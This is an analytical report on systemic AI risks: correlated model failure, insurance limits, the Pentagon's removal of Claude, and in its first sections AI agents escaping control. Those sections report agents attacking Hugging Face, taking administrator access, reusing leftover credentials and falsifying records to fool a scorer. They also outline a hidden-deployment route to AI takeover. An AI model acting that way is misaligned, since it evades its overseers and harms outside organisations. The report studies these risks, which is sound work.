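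Alderson's technical point is stronger. Hugging Face runs models and code from strangers as part of its service, so attackers have far more openings there than at most organisations. The break-in is therefore a poor guide to how the same agents would perform against a well-defended bank. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) also urged security professionals to keep the event in perspective, while accepting that AI was making real advances in hacking.

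Others thought people were playing down the danger. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few seemed ready to acknowledge the implications. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the security and technology think tank IST, treated the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases as warning signs of a loss of control. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expected more incidents of the same type.

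The incidents are strong evidence that one deployer's agents can attack outsiders without anyone intending it, but much weaker evidence that agents could survive a determined effort to shut them down. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of the remaining agents waited for it to return or told the others that it was gone.

### Cotra's argument about a hidden deployment

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in a personal essay quoted by Platformer that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra's starting point was the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when typically one agent altered a test or read a hidden answer. In the Hugging Face case, hundreds of agents cooperated on projects that outlasted individual agents.

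Cotra thinks that leading agents will probably be able to set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. In such a deployment, agents would keep running on the company's computers without its staff knowing. The forecast is only about ability and does not predict that agents will do this by then.

A hidden deployment could lead to takeover in several steps. The agents first weaken the systems that might expose them. The company, unaware, keeps supplying computing power and training more capable models, which the agents recruit. As the company delegates more of its work to AI, the agents gain control of its operations and its next models. By then, governments and militaries may depend fully on those models, which would let the agents seize power by force.

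The hidden deployment could happen at a single company, and the events at OpenAI make it more plausible. Agents there gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an agent in a separate test used credentials that earlier agents had left behind. But the agents made little effort to hide from people, and when they tried to falsify records, they were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Cotra worries that future agents could use the same skills against human investigators if they aimed to deceive them.

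OpenAI has since made the first step harder by requiring monitoring of agents' reasoning in training and evaluation runs that use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether this is enough depends on how well the monitors work against agents trying to evade them, which tests on the July transcripts cannot show. Outsiders may also never learn whether the forecast was right, because a successful hidden deployment would produce no public incident.

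The middle of the argument depends on how much work a single company hands over to its own agents. A laboratory could automate most of its research while ordinary firms still used AI mainly to draft emails. The last step instead assumes that governments and militaries rely on the systems, so it depends on aggregate adoption, weighted by how critical the work is. Economic dependence raises a similar problem, since people may be unable to withdraw a system even after discovering it is unsafe.

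Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance of a hidden deployment, a 20% chance that it then gains control of the company, and a 10% chance that governments and militaries depend on the company enough for a takeover to succeed. The chance of all three is 0.6%. If the last figure rises to 50%, the total rises to 3%, but the chance of a hidden deployment is still 30%. Slow adoption by governments therefore offers some protection against takeover but almost none against a hidden deployment. It also does little to prevent lesser harms, as the attack on Hugging Face shows.

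### Which requirements for rogue replication adoption makes easier

In 2024, METR described a different way for agents to escape control, which it called rogue replication. Somebody steals a model's weights or a developer releases them, and agents based on the model begin operating without human control. They earn or steal money, obtain computing power and make more copies of themselves. They spread across many hidden machines, which makes them hard for the authorities to shut down. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication if agents became capable enough.

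The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need to do most of this, because OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the computing power and started thousands of copies. An agent hidden inside a laboratory would have the same advantages. The 2024 description therefore now covers only one route to uncontrolled agents, and probably not the quickest, but it is still useful for working out what wider adoption would change.

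Uncontrolled agents will probably find it easier to get money as adoption grows. If businesses routinely pay agents for work and let them hold payment accounts, an uncontrolled agent can earn an income without looking unusual. Getting money may still be an obstacle today. Anthropic reports that during the test in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, the model needed a phone number and tried several ways to get the money for one. All of them failed, and it eventually found a free way around the problem. The model was only trying to finish a task, so the test is weak evidence of how well it would do if making money were its main goal. Fraud could also provide an income, even if no businesses adopted agents.

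The effect of wide adoption on uncontrolled agents' access to computing power is less clear. A larger market gives them more providers to rent from, more customers to hide among and more access keys to steal. But strong demand makes computing power more expensive, and providers may check their customers more carefully after incidents like these.

The number of possible hosts grows as people install agents on poorly secured machines. Most of these machines could not run a leading model, which needs specialised chips, but they could run the software that directs an agent while the model runs elsewhere. The exposed copies of OpenClaw show that enthusiasts can provide tens of thousands of possible hosts before typical firms adopt agents. The first agent to copy itself beyond human control might therefore need very little adoption, but the number of copies it could sustain would depend much more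 on how many machines, accounts and customers it could reach.

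## Correlated failure when many firms use the same model

A firm that supervises its agents carefully can still fail on the same day as its competitors if they all rely on the same model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three providers. The risk is adoption-driven because correlated failure on a large scale requires many firms, or a few very important ones, to use agents for work that matters. Concentration, meaning how much critical work depends on a single model or provider, is a better measure of this risk than the typical firm's use of AI.

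Firms that share a model can fail together when its provider has an outage or releases a faulty update. They can also fail together while the service works normally, if their agents all misjudge a situation in the same way. Neither failure requires contact between the firms, unlike an attack that spreads from agent to agent. A second provider protects well against an outage, but it helps less with misjudgments if models from different companies make the same mistakes.

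### Why adding firms does not average the risk away

Suppose that n firms each fail with probability p in a given year. Let ρ be the correlation between any two firms' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the share of firms that fail is

p(1 − p)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

Each of the n firms contributes a variance of p(1 − p), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of different firms contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p). Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the formula.

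If p is 1% and there are 10,000 firms, an average of 100 fail per year, whatever the correlation. If ρ is 0, the standard deviation is about 10 firms, so nearly every year has between 70 and 130 failures. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315 firms.

Adding firms shrinks only the term (1 − ρ)/n, which represents separate failures that average out in a large group. The term ρ represents causes that affect many firms at once, and a new firm that uses the same model is exposed to them too. If the economy grows to a million firms and ρ is 0, the standard deviation falls from 0.1% of firms to 0.01%. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 3.1%, which is now more than 31,000 firms.

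The number of failures cannot fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 implies that most years are better than average and a few are far worse. For example, there might be no failures in ten years out of eleven and about 1,100 in the eleventh. Or about 90 firms might fail in a normal year and all 10,000 once in a thousand years. Both patterns have an average of about 100 and a correlation of about 0.1, so someone who knew p and ρ exactly still could not work out the worst loss from them.

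Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar result for agents that share a model. Both work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. In their analysis, adding more agents cannot reduce the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level, and a bad update acts as a shock to all of them. A shared model is also attractive to attackers, because the reward can grow with the number of users while the cost of the attack stays the same.

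Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove this floor and that the only way to do so is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. This conclusion rests partly on their assumption that no review can intercept an irreversible action. Their numbers are illustrative, so the paper describes how the risk behaves but does not estimate its size.

### Trading agents in a simulated market

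*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) measured correlation between language models and tested its effects in a simulated financial market. A simulated market suits this test because researchers can set an asset's true value and measure how far its price strays from it.

They divided each model's trading into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between price and true value, as when an agent buys an asset that costs $100 and is worth $120. The non-corrective part is everything else, including reactions to recent price trends, commentary or the agent's own holdings. These reactions largely cancel out if they differ from agent to agent, but if the agents react in the same way at the same time, they push the price away from the true value.

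In the first experiment, seven models each responded to 64 scenarios that varied the price gap, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers averaged five responses per scenario, removed the part that the price gap explained and compared the rest, the non-corrective trading, across all 21 pairs of models. This trading was more alike when the two models had greater general ability, which is different from skill at trading. General ability and whether the models shared a provider together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when ability was measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. They explained about 48% when it was measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Sharing a provider made no significant difference in either case.

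A single model's non-corrective trading had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could remove only about half of this, leaving at least 0.010. That corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.5 between models, far above the 0.1 in the example with 10,000 firms, though the higher figure describes ordinary trading decisions rather than failures.

The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because each model appears in six of them and one unusual model could strongly affect the result. The paper's appendix lists eight models rather than seven. One of them, GPT-5.4-nano, is second from the bottom on MMLU-Pro but third from the top on Chatbot Arena, so the models' ranking depends a good deal on the measure.

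The researchers then ran markets with a single asset for 100 rounds. Its true value jumped from 100 to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 after two-thirds. In each market, some traders were agents that all ran on the same model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite), and the rest were "noise traders" that bought and sold at random.

Similar behaviour helps when the agents' shared judgement is right. When agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of traders grew. When all the traders were agents, the price was off by an average of 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet, which responded most cautiously to a price gap.

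In the last experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary each round. The commentary was generic and mixed in one version, while in the other all eight pieces claimed that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did when it was misleading. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Each added agent increased the error because it repeated the others' mistake.

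### Whether better agents made the market riskier

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes are more likely to match those of other models. In a large population of agents, the risk that does not average out is the correlation multiplied by the variance of one agent's non-corrective trading. Suppose a new generation of models halves that variance from 0.02 to 0.01. If the correlation rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the remaining risk falls from 0.006 to 0.005. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the risk grows to 0.008. Better models therefore increase the risk to the system only if the correlation rises by a larger factor than the variance falls. Ross and colleagues found that correlation rises with capability, but they did not show that the product of correlation and variance also rises.

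The results with misleading commentary are more direct evidence. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, did worst, and Gemini, the least capable, did best. But the researchers tested only three models and ran each condition three times. The commentary also included an instruction, so Sonnet may have done badly partly because it follows instructions well. Firms could address that by telling their agents to distrust outside advice.

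The simulation cannot show how often such a failure would happen, because the researchers gave every agent the same false commentary every time. Real traders read different sources, and some would notice that the price no longer matched the company's earnings. Real markets also contain many connected assets, and institutions that could dampen or amplify the error. Each simulated market used only one model, so the experiment did not test whether a mixture of models would be safer. The researchers also did not vary the number of agents, which would be the natural test of the formula. Some of the similarity came from the set-up, since agents that began with the same holdings tended to run out of cash or shares at around the same time.

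Still, something similar happened in a real market without language models during the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading programs with similar rules briefly wiped nearly $1 trillion off share values. The simulation makes it more plausible that language models could behave this way, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

### How often different models make the same mistake

A 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Ross and colleagues, compared more than 350 language models using test questions instead of trades. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Goel and colleagues, whom Ross and colleagues also cite, found that more capable models agree more often on their errors, which supports the result from the seven trading models.

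The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, so it is not a value of ρ, which depends on how often both are wrong at once. If two models each fail on 1% of tasks, both fail on one task in 10,000 when their failures are independent, and on about 11 in 10,000 when ρ is 0.1. A bank that wants to know whether a second model would catch the first one's errors needs to know how often both fail on its own tasks, which a general test can't show.

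It is also unclear how much a firm gains by mixing providers. Kim and colleagues attributed much of the agreement to shared architectures. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, but with only seven models they could easily have missed a real one. Models might become alike because companies train them on overlapping data or towards the answers that people prefer. Competition on the same tests could have the same effect, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. This matters little for outages, because a firm with a working backup from another company can carry on even if both models would misread the same news.

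Correlated errors can also cause trouble inside one organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for agents that share weaknesses because they run on similar models. If a company has one agent write software and another review it, the reviewer may miss the errors that the writer tends to make. A single firm that uses agents heavily can therefore suffer a small correlated failure long before most firms use them.

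### Algorithmic monoculture and its critics

Researchers call reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", after the practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) used a simple model to show why sensible firms might adopt the same algorithm. In the model, two firms hire one candidate each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own algorithm or with a more accurate shared one.

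Under some conditions, two hiring firms each do better with a shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet their hires are worse on average than if both had used their own rankings. When they share the algorithm, the firm that chooses second takes the next candidate on the same list, so one misjudgement can spoil both hires, whereas a separate list would add new information. Each firm considers only its own accuracy, not what the group loses when everyone relies on the same source.

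Raghavan has since argued, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose. The paper mainly disputes the claim that a shared hiring algorithm shuts some people out of work altogether. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety. Even when firms share an algorithm, the runner-up at one firm may be the best candidate left for the next, so rejection by one does not mean rejection by all.

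They accept that separate algorithms can bring more information to a decision, but give three reasons why the advantage may be small. Separate algorithms make overlapping errors because their makers train them on similar data. Firms that are free to choose have an incentive to seek information that their rivals lack. And a single algorithm can combine the outputs of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a combined algorithm picked the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. They say that combining algorithms may be too expensive in practice.

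Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the strongest objection to monoculture may be that it reduces experimentation. If a good candidate makes a poor start, everyone who relies on the same records may stop giving that person a chance. With separate records, someone else is more likely to discover the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan expect this problem to be milder in practice because large platforms deliberately try uncertain options.

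This convincingly answers the claim about exclusion from jobs, but it depends on the fact that two firms cannot hire the same person, so firms that share a ranking must still make different choices. Nothing similar prevents 10,000 firms from losing the same service at once. Hedden and Raghavan note that awards differ from jobs in this way, since every film festival could honour the same actor, but they do not examine simultaneous breakdowns.

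Their point about incentives partly applies here. A shop that stays open while its rivals' systems are down gains customers, which is a reason to pay for a backup. But a hospital that stays open also benefits patients and neighbouring hospitals, who don't pay for its backup. So firms will probably buy less protection than would be best for everyone.

### What the CrowdStrike outage shows about concentration

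In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to important systems. CrowdStrike sold its software mainly to large organisations, so the affected machines did far more important work than the average computer.

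Anyone who looked only at how many Windows users ran CrowdStrike's software would have badly underestimated the danger of a failure. The same could happen with AI agents. If a few payment processors, airlines and hospitals rely on one model, its failure could disrupt a whole country, even if the typical firm still uses AI mainly for drafting emails.

The work that stops when one provider fails can be estimated as

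share of critical work that depends on agents × the provider's share of that work

If only 10% of an economy's firms use agents, but those firms do 40% of the critical work and all use the same provider, an outage at that provider stops 40% of critical work. If instead 80% of firms use agents and do 80% of the critical work, but spread it evenly over 20 providers, an outage at one provider stops only 4%. Adoption is eight times higher in the second case, but the worst single-provider outage stops a tenth as much work. Adoption still limits the damage, because an outage can only stop work that depends on agents.

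A large number of firms gives little protection if a few of them do most of the work. The variance formula can account for this by replacing 1/n with the sum of the squares of each firm's share of the work. If ten firms out of 10,000 each do 5% of the critical work and the rest split the other half equally, that sum is about 0.025. The economy then has about the same risk as one with 40 equal firms, even before accounting for correlation between them.

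If three providers serve more than 80% of deployments, at least one of them serves over a quarter. But that figure counts a marketing chatbot the same as an agent that approves payments. To estimate the damage from an outage, researchers would need to know which models critical firms use, for which tasks, and whether they have a working fallback. Access through a cloud provider can hide the concentration, because two firms that buy from different software companies may be using the same model without knowing it.

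Recovering from a model failure could be easier or harder than recovering from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under two hours, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. If a cloud-based model stops working, its provider can restore it for all customers at once, so recovery may be faster. If the model makes bad decisions for a few hours, restoring it does not reverse the payments that agents have already sent. Recovery could also take much longer if firms no longer have staff who can do the agents' work.

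Insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage were between several hundred million dollars and $1.5 billion, according to Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake*. The article also reports industry estimates of $5 billion to $15 billion in losses from an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because insurance covers only part of what an outage costs. The outages show that one supplier's fault can already cause losses at many organisations in a single day, although neither was a failure of AI agents.

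### How insurers separate large losses from simultaneous ones

Traditional insurance relies on groups of customers whose risks are not correlated, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told a US Senate subcommittee (*Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, Kalinich has also said that insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million but could be overwhelmed if an error at an AI provider led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims at once. The single loss might come from one company's misfiring agent, as Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* explains.

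The contrast also depends on the size of each claim, since 10,000 claims of $40,000 would total only $400 million. Suppose instead that an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It pays an average of $100 million a year. If the claims are independent, $130 million is enough for almost any year. If the same average comes from ten years without claims and 1,100 claims in the eleventh, the insurer needs $1.1 billion in that year. If every customer claims at once, it needs $10 billion, which equals 100 years of average claims.

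Higher premiums would not necessarily solve this. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst simultaneous loss. The paper compared 55 AI threats with 26 types of insurance, relying mainly on public descriptions rather than signed contracts. Several products covered errors at one firm, such as invented facts or leaked data, but no product covered the combined losses of many firms when a shared model fails.

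Insurers have started to write this distinction into their policies. Tom's Hardware reports that Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded events that could cause widespread incidents at once. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at AI model providers for now, while offering clearer cover for other agent risks. A firm may therefore be able to insure against an isolated mistake by its own agent but not against one that its competitors' agents also make that day.

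Trout and colleagues also describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage, roughly seven to twenty times the estimated losses from the November 2025 outage. They warn that it could reduce economic output by several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They compare the withdrawal of cover with the aftermath of the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when a lack of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. In an AI catastrophe, even firms whose agents still worked might have to stop using them because they could no longer get insurance.

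Rosanes points out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that the $100 billion figure is a scenario, not a forecast. It describes how bad an event could be but not how likely it is, so it cannot be used to calculate an expected yearly loss.

Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, made a related argument in a white paper with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Testudo, described by Mixides (2026). A flaw in a widely used model could cause losses in many industries and countries at once, according to Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*. A hurricane affects a limited area, so an insurer can balance policies in Florida with policies in Japan. That balance protects the insurer much less if customers in both places rely on the same model.

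All of these organisations stand to gain from concern about AI losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the work on the $100 billion scenario, certifies and insures AI agents. Its co-authors on that work include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and of other insurers. Testudo provides AI liability cover, as The Royal Gazette notes, and Gallagher Re's *Artificial intelligence liability risks* advertises help in developing such products. Rosanes reports that some people in the industry suspect AIUC's warnings are overstated because it stands to gain from them.

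Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust the size of the scenario, but it explains the exclusions less well, because an insurer that refuses to cover widespread events gives up premiums. The exclusions suggest that insurers are worried about simultaneous losses, though they may only mean that nobody yet knows how to price that risk.

Some specialists doubt that AI has created this kind of risk. Berninger, quoted in Actuarial Review, says that language models do not affect a thousand organisations at once, but that attackers who use them to carry out ten times as many attacks could produce a similar pattern of claims. This seems right for many separate attacks, but it does not address an outage or faulty update at a provider, which would affect all of its customers without any attacker.

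Insurers may also learn to manage the problem. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, notes that cyber insurance developed through scenarios and estimates of exposure before long claims records existed. Insurers could do the same for agents by recording which model each customer uses and limiting how much cover they sell to users of any one provider. This would protect insurers, but it would reduce the economy's losses only if it also led firms to change providers or keep a backup.

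CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government prepare a backstop, like the one for nuclear accidents, for losses too large for private insurers. Trout and colleagues suggest adding a shared insurance fund for the developers of leading models. These schemes could pay for the damage and prevent insurers from withdrawing in a panic, but a hospital that has lost its scheduling system would still need another way to schedule patients that day.

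## Economic dependence and the removal of Claude from US defence work

Economic dependence is the risk that withdrawing agents would stop important work for too long. It is hard to measure before that happens. The US Department of Defense provided a partial test in 2026, when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems. The removal took about seven months, and other companies' models took over the work. One large organisation had therefore come to depend on a single supplier while most ordinary firms could still manage without AI. For the economy as a whole, the risk depends on wide adoption, and it probably grows with both the number of users and the number of years people have relied on AI.

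### What counts as dependence

A firm can use agents constantly without depending on them. What matters is how much it would lose if they disappeared, which is roughly

V × s × T + C

Here V is the daily value of the firm's work, s is the share of that work that stops, T is the number of days until people or another system takes over, and C is the cost of arranging the replacement.

Suppose a design studio and a wholesaler each do $1 million of work a day. The studio uses agents in 80% of its tasks, but its staff can still do everything themselves. If losing the agents stops 10% of its work for one day, it loses $100,000 of work. The wholesaler uses agents in 5% of its tasks, but these include approving every payment, and it no longer employs anyone who knows how to do that. If losing the agents stops half of its work for 60 days, it loses $30 million of work, 300 times as much as the studio.

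Advance notice can greatly reduce the loss. If a replacement takes R days to arrange and the firm has N days' notice, work stops for only R − N days, or not at all if N is at least R. With two months' notice, the wholesaler would pay only for the replacement.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused a final demand on 26 February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The next day, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because, as PBS reported, military platforms already contained the technology. Hegseth also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label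 the government had never applied to an American company.

On 6 March, Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that contractors had the same 180 days to stop using them in defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for mission-critical activities that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. A unit requesting an exemption also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk.

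Until shortly before the designation, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The military was using it in the war with Iran, mainly to sort and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become.

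Progress was slow at first. In mid-March, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, expected to need more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran to another model (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported in June that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The work on Maven, Palantir software that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier.

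The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC said the department had planned to stop using it by the end of August but took about two months longer because Claude was in several systems. The dates suggest a delay closer to one month.

### The court rulings

Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California permanently blocked some of them but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a separate 2018 procurement law.

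Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would grant the request. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will probably not have to use Claude again.

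### Whether the military lost anything

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than either. Both men had reasons to play down any difficulty, because Palantir sells Maven and Michael was defending his own department's decision.

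Their claim is still plausible, because the department could keep using Claude until it had a replacement. It had about as much notice as it needed to switch, so T was close to zero. If Anthropic had switched Claude off on 27 February, some of the work might have stopped for weeks or months. The smooth handover therefore doesn't contradict the alarm among defence leaders in March. Officials didn't say how much the replacement cost, and the cost may have been high.

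Some contractors were more exposed than others. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single model supplier, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence. Michael later called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home what took four hours on government systems, where it was impossible to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. This is one person's account, but it suggests that many defence staff had no agents even before Claude was removed. The Pentagon may have depended heavily on Claude for intelligence analysis but hardly at all for ordinary office work.

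### Dependence on one supplier and on AI in general

The Pentagon replaced Claude with other AI models, so its experience is weak evidence of whether it could manage without AI. According to Sankar, planning 1,000 strikes used to take 50 people two weeks, and one person can now do it in four hours. Assuming 40-hour weeks, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. If every AI model disappeared, the military would need a thousand times as many hours of work or have to plan far fewer strikes. Sankar has an interest in making AI sound impressive, but even a tenfold difference would make losing every model much more serious than losing one supplier.

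Having several suppliers also makes the last step of Cotra's takeover argument less likely, because that step requires militaries to depend fully on one company's models.

The case is also a poor guide to how quickly a whole economy could change supplier. The move was probably slower than it would be for most firms, because each new model needs security approval for use on classified systems. But the Pentagon could order its staff and contractors to switch, which few customers can do, and several large companies were competing for its work.

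Those companies also needed to find computing power for only one new customer. If a provider handling 30% of all AI work shut down, the others would have to increase their output by about 43% to serve everyone. New data centres take a long time to build, so many customers might have to wait or pay much more, even if they had prepared their software to switch models.

### Sudden but short withdrawals

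Outages come without notice but usually end quickly. One of the best-documented outages of 2026, the PocketOS accident in April, left car rental firms without an ordinary database for about 30 hours. Losing an AI agent because of an outage at its provider would create a similar problem. A firm can often survive a day without a system by postponing work and catching up later, but it might close if the system never returned. Estimates based on short outages therefore tend to understate the harm from a lasting withdrawal.

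PBS News Hour's *Anthropic disables AI model after U.S. security directive* (2026) reports that in June the US government forced Anthropic to disable a new model, citing security concerns. This removal was also sudden, but customers had little time to reorganise their work around the model beforehand and could presumably go back to an older one.

Losing a system that many critical organisations rely on would be most dangerous if the loss were sudden and permanent. The Pentagon had months to prepare, and PocketOS's customers had their system back within days, so neither case provides much evidence of what such a loss would do.

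### Why most firms could still manage without AI

Most firms seem much less dependent on AI than the Pentagon's intelligence analysts were. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, yet more than 90% of executives reported no effect on employment at their firms over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, losing it would add 1.5 hours of work. Most could absorb that by working slightly longer or dropping their least useful tasks. Firms' most common use of AI was generating text, followed by creating images and processing data, and their staff could presumably still do much of this without it. Use can be high while dependence is low if the old way of working is still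 available and only a little slower.

The answer about employment is good evidence of low dependence, because a firm that has kept its staff can usually give them their old work back. But a firm can become dependent without cutting staff. If it hands its bookkeeping to an agent and moves its bookkeepers into sales, employment and sales per employee may not change much, but a few years later it might have nobody who can do the accounts.

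The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, before much of this year's growth in agents, and executives may not know how much their employees use AI. The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

Newer evidence suggests that dependence is growing faster in some occupations than in the economy as a whole. By April 2026, Claude Code's users averaged 20 hours a week with it, so losing it would disrupt their work much more than it would disrupt the wider economy, although many could switch to a rival agent. In November, the economist Jason Furman still described the signs of economy-wide productivity gains from AI as debatable and not large.

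Adoption can even lower profits at first. *The Innovation Tax* (Kikuchi, 2026) estimated that adopting generative AI reduced US banks' return on equity by about 4.3 percentage points, and by more at smaller banks. If so, a bank that gave up AI at this early stage might lose little beyond what it had already spent. But the estimate seems too large to reflect AI projects alone. The paper counts a bank as an adopter if its regulatory filings mention generative AI, and it covers a period when several US banks failed and interest rates rose sharply.

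### How lost skills could make AI harder to give up

The loss from giving up AI can grow over time even if use stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) describes this as a ratchet in a model of professional investors, who each divide weight between AI and human judgement. When AI seems more accurate, investors rely on it more and get less practice. Their own judgement then worsens, so AI looks even better by comparison and they rely on it still more.

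Two other forces make it harder for investors to stop relying on AI. Fund managers copy one another, because a manager who ignores the consensus and does badly may be fired. AI predictions also seem more accurate than they are, because when many investors act on the same prediction, their trades move the price and partly make the prediction come true.

Meng and Chen measure skill by the variance of an investor's errors, which each period multiplies by

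1 + κd

The constant κ is the rate at which skill fades. If κ is 2% a month and investors give AI half the weight, the variance grows by 1% a month, or about 82% over five years.

Returning to the old level of adoption does not restore the old market, because human judgement has become worse. Suppose that once 60% of investors use AI, nearly all the others soon follow. After several years, the share might have to fall below 40% before human judgement became attractive enough for the market to recover. Meng and Chen show that the gap between these two thresholds is wider when skills fade faster and when investors rely on AI for longer. Their model has no gap if skills do not fade and nothing else makes human judgement a worse alternative over time.

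The result also depends on different AI systems sharing some errors, and on prices affecting the real value of assets, as when a falling share price makes it harder for a company to borrow. Investors must be averse to risk, find AI more attractive as others adopt it, and face enough pressure to conform. Most importantly, the model assumes that people lose skill whenever they rely on AI at all.

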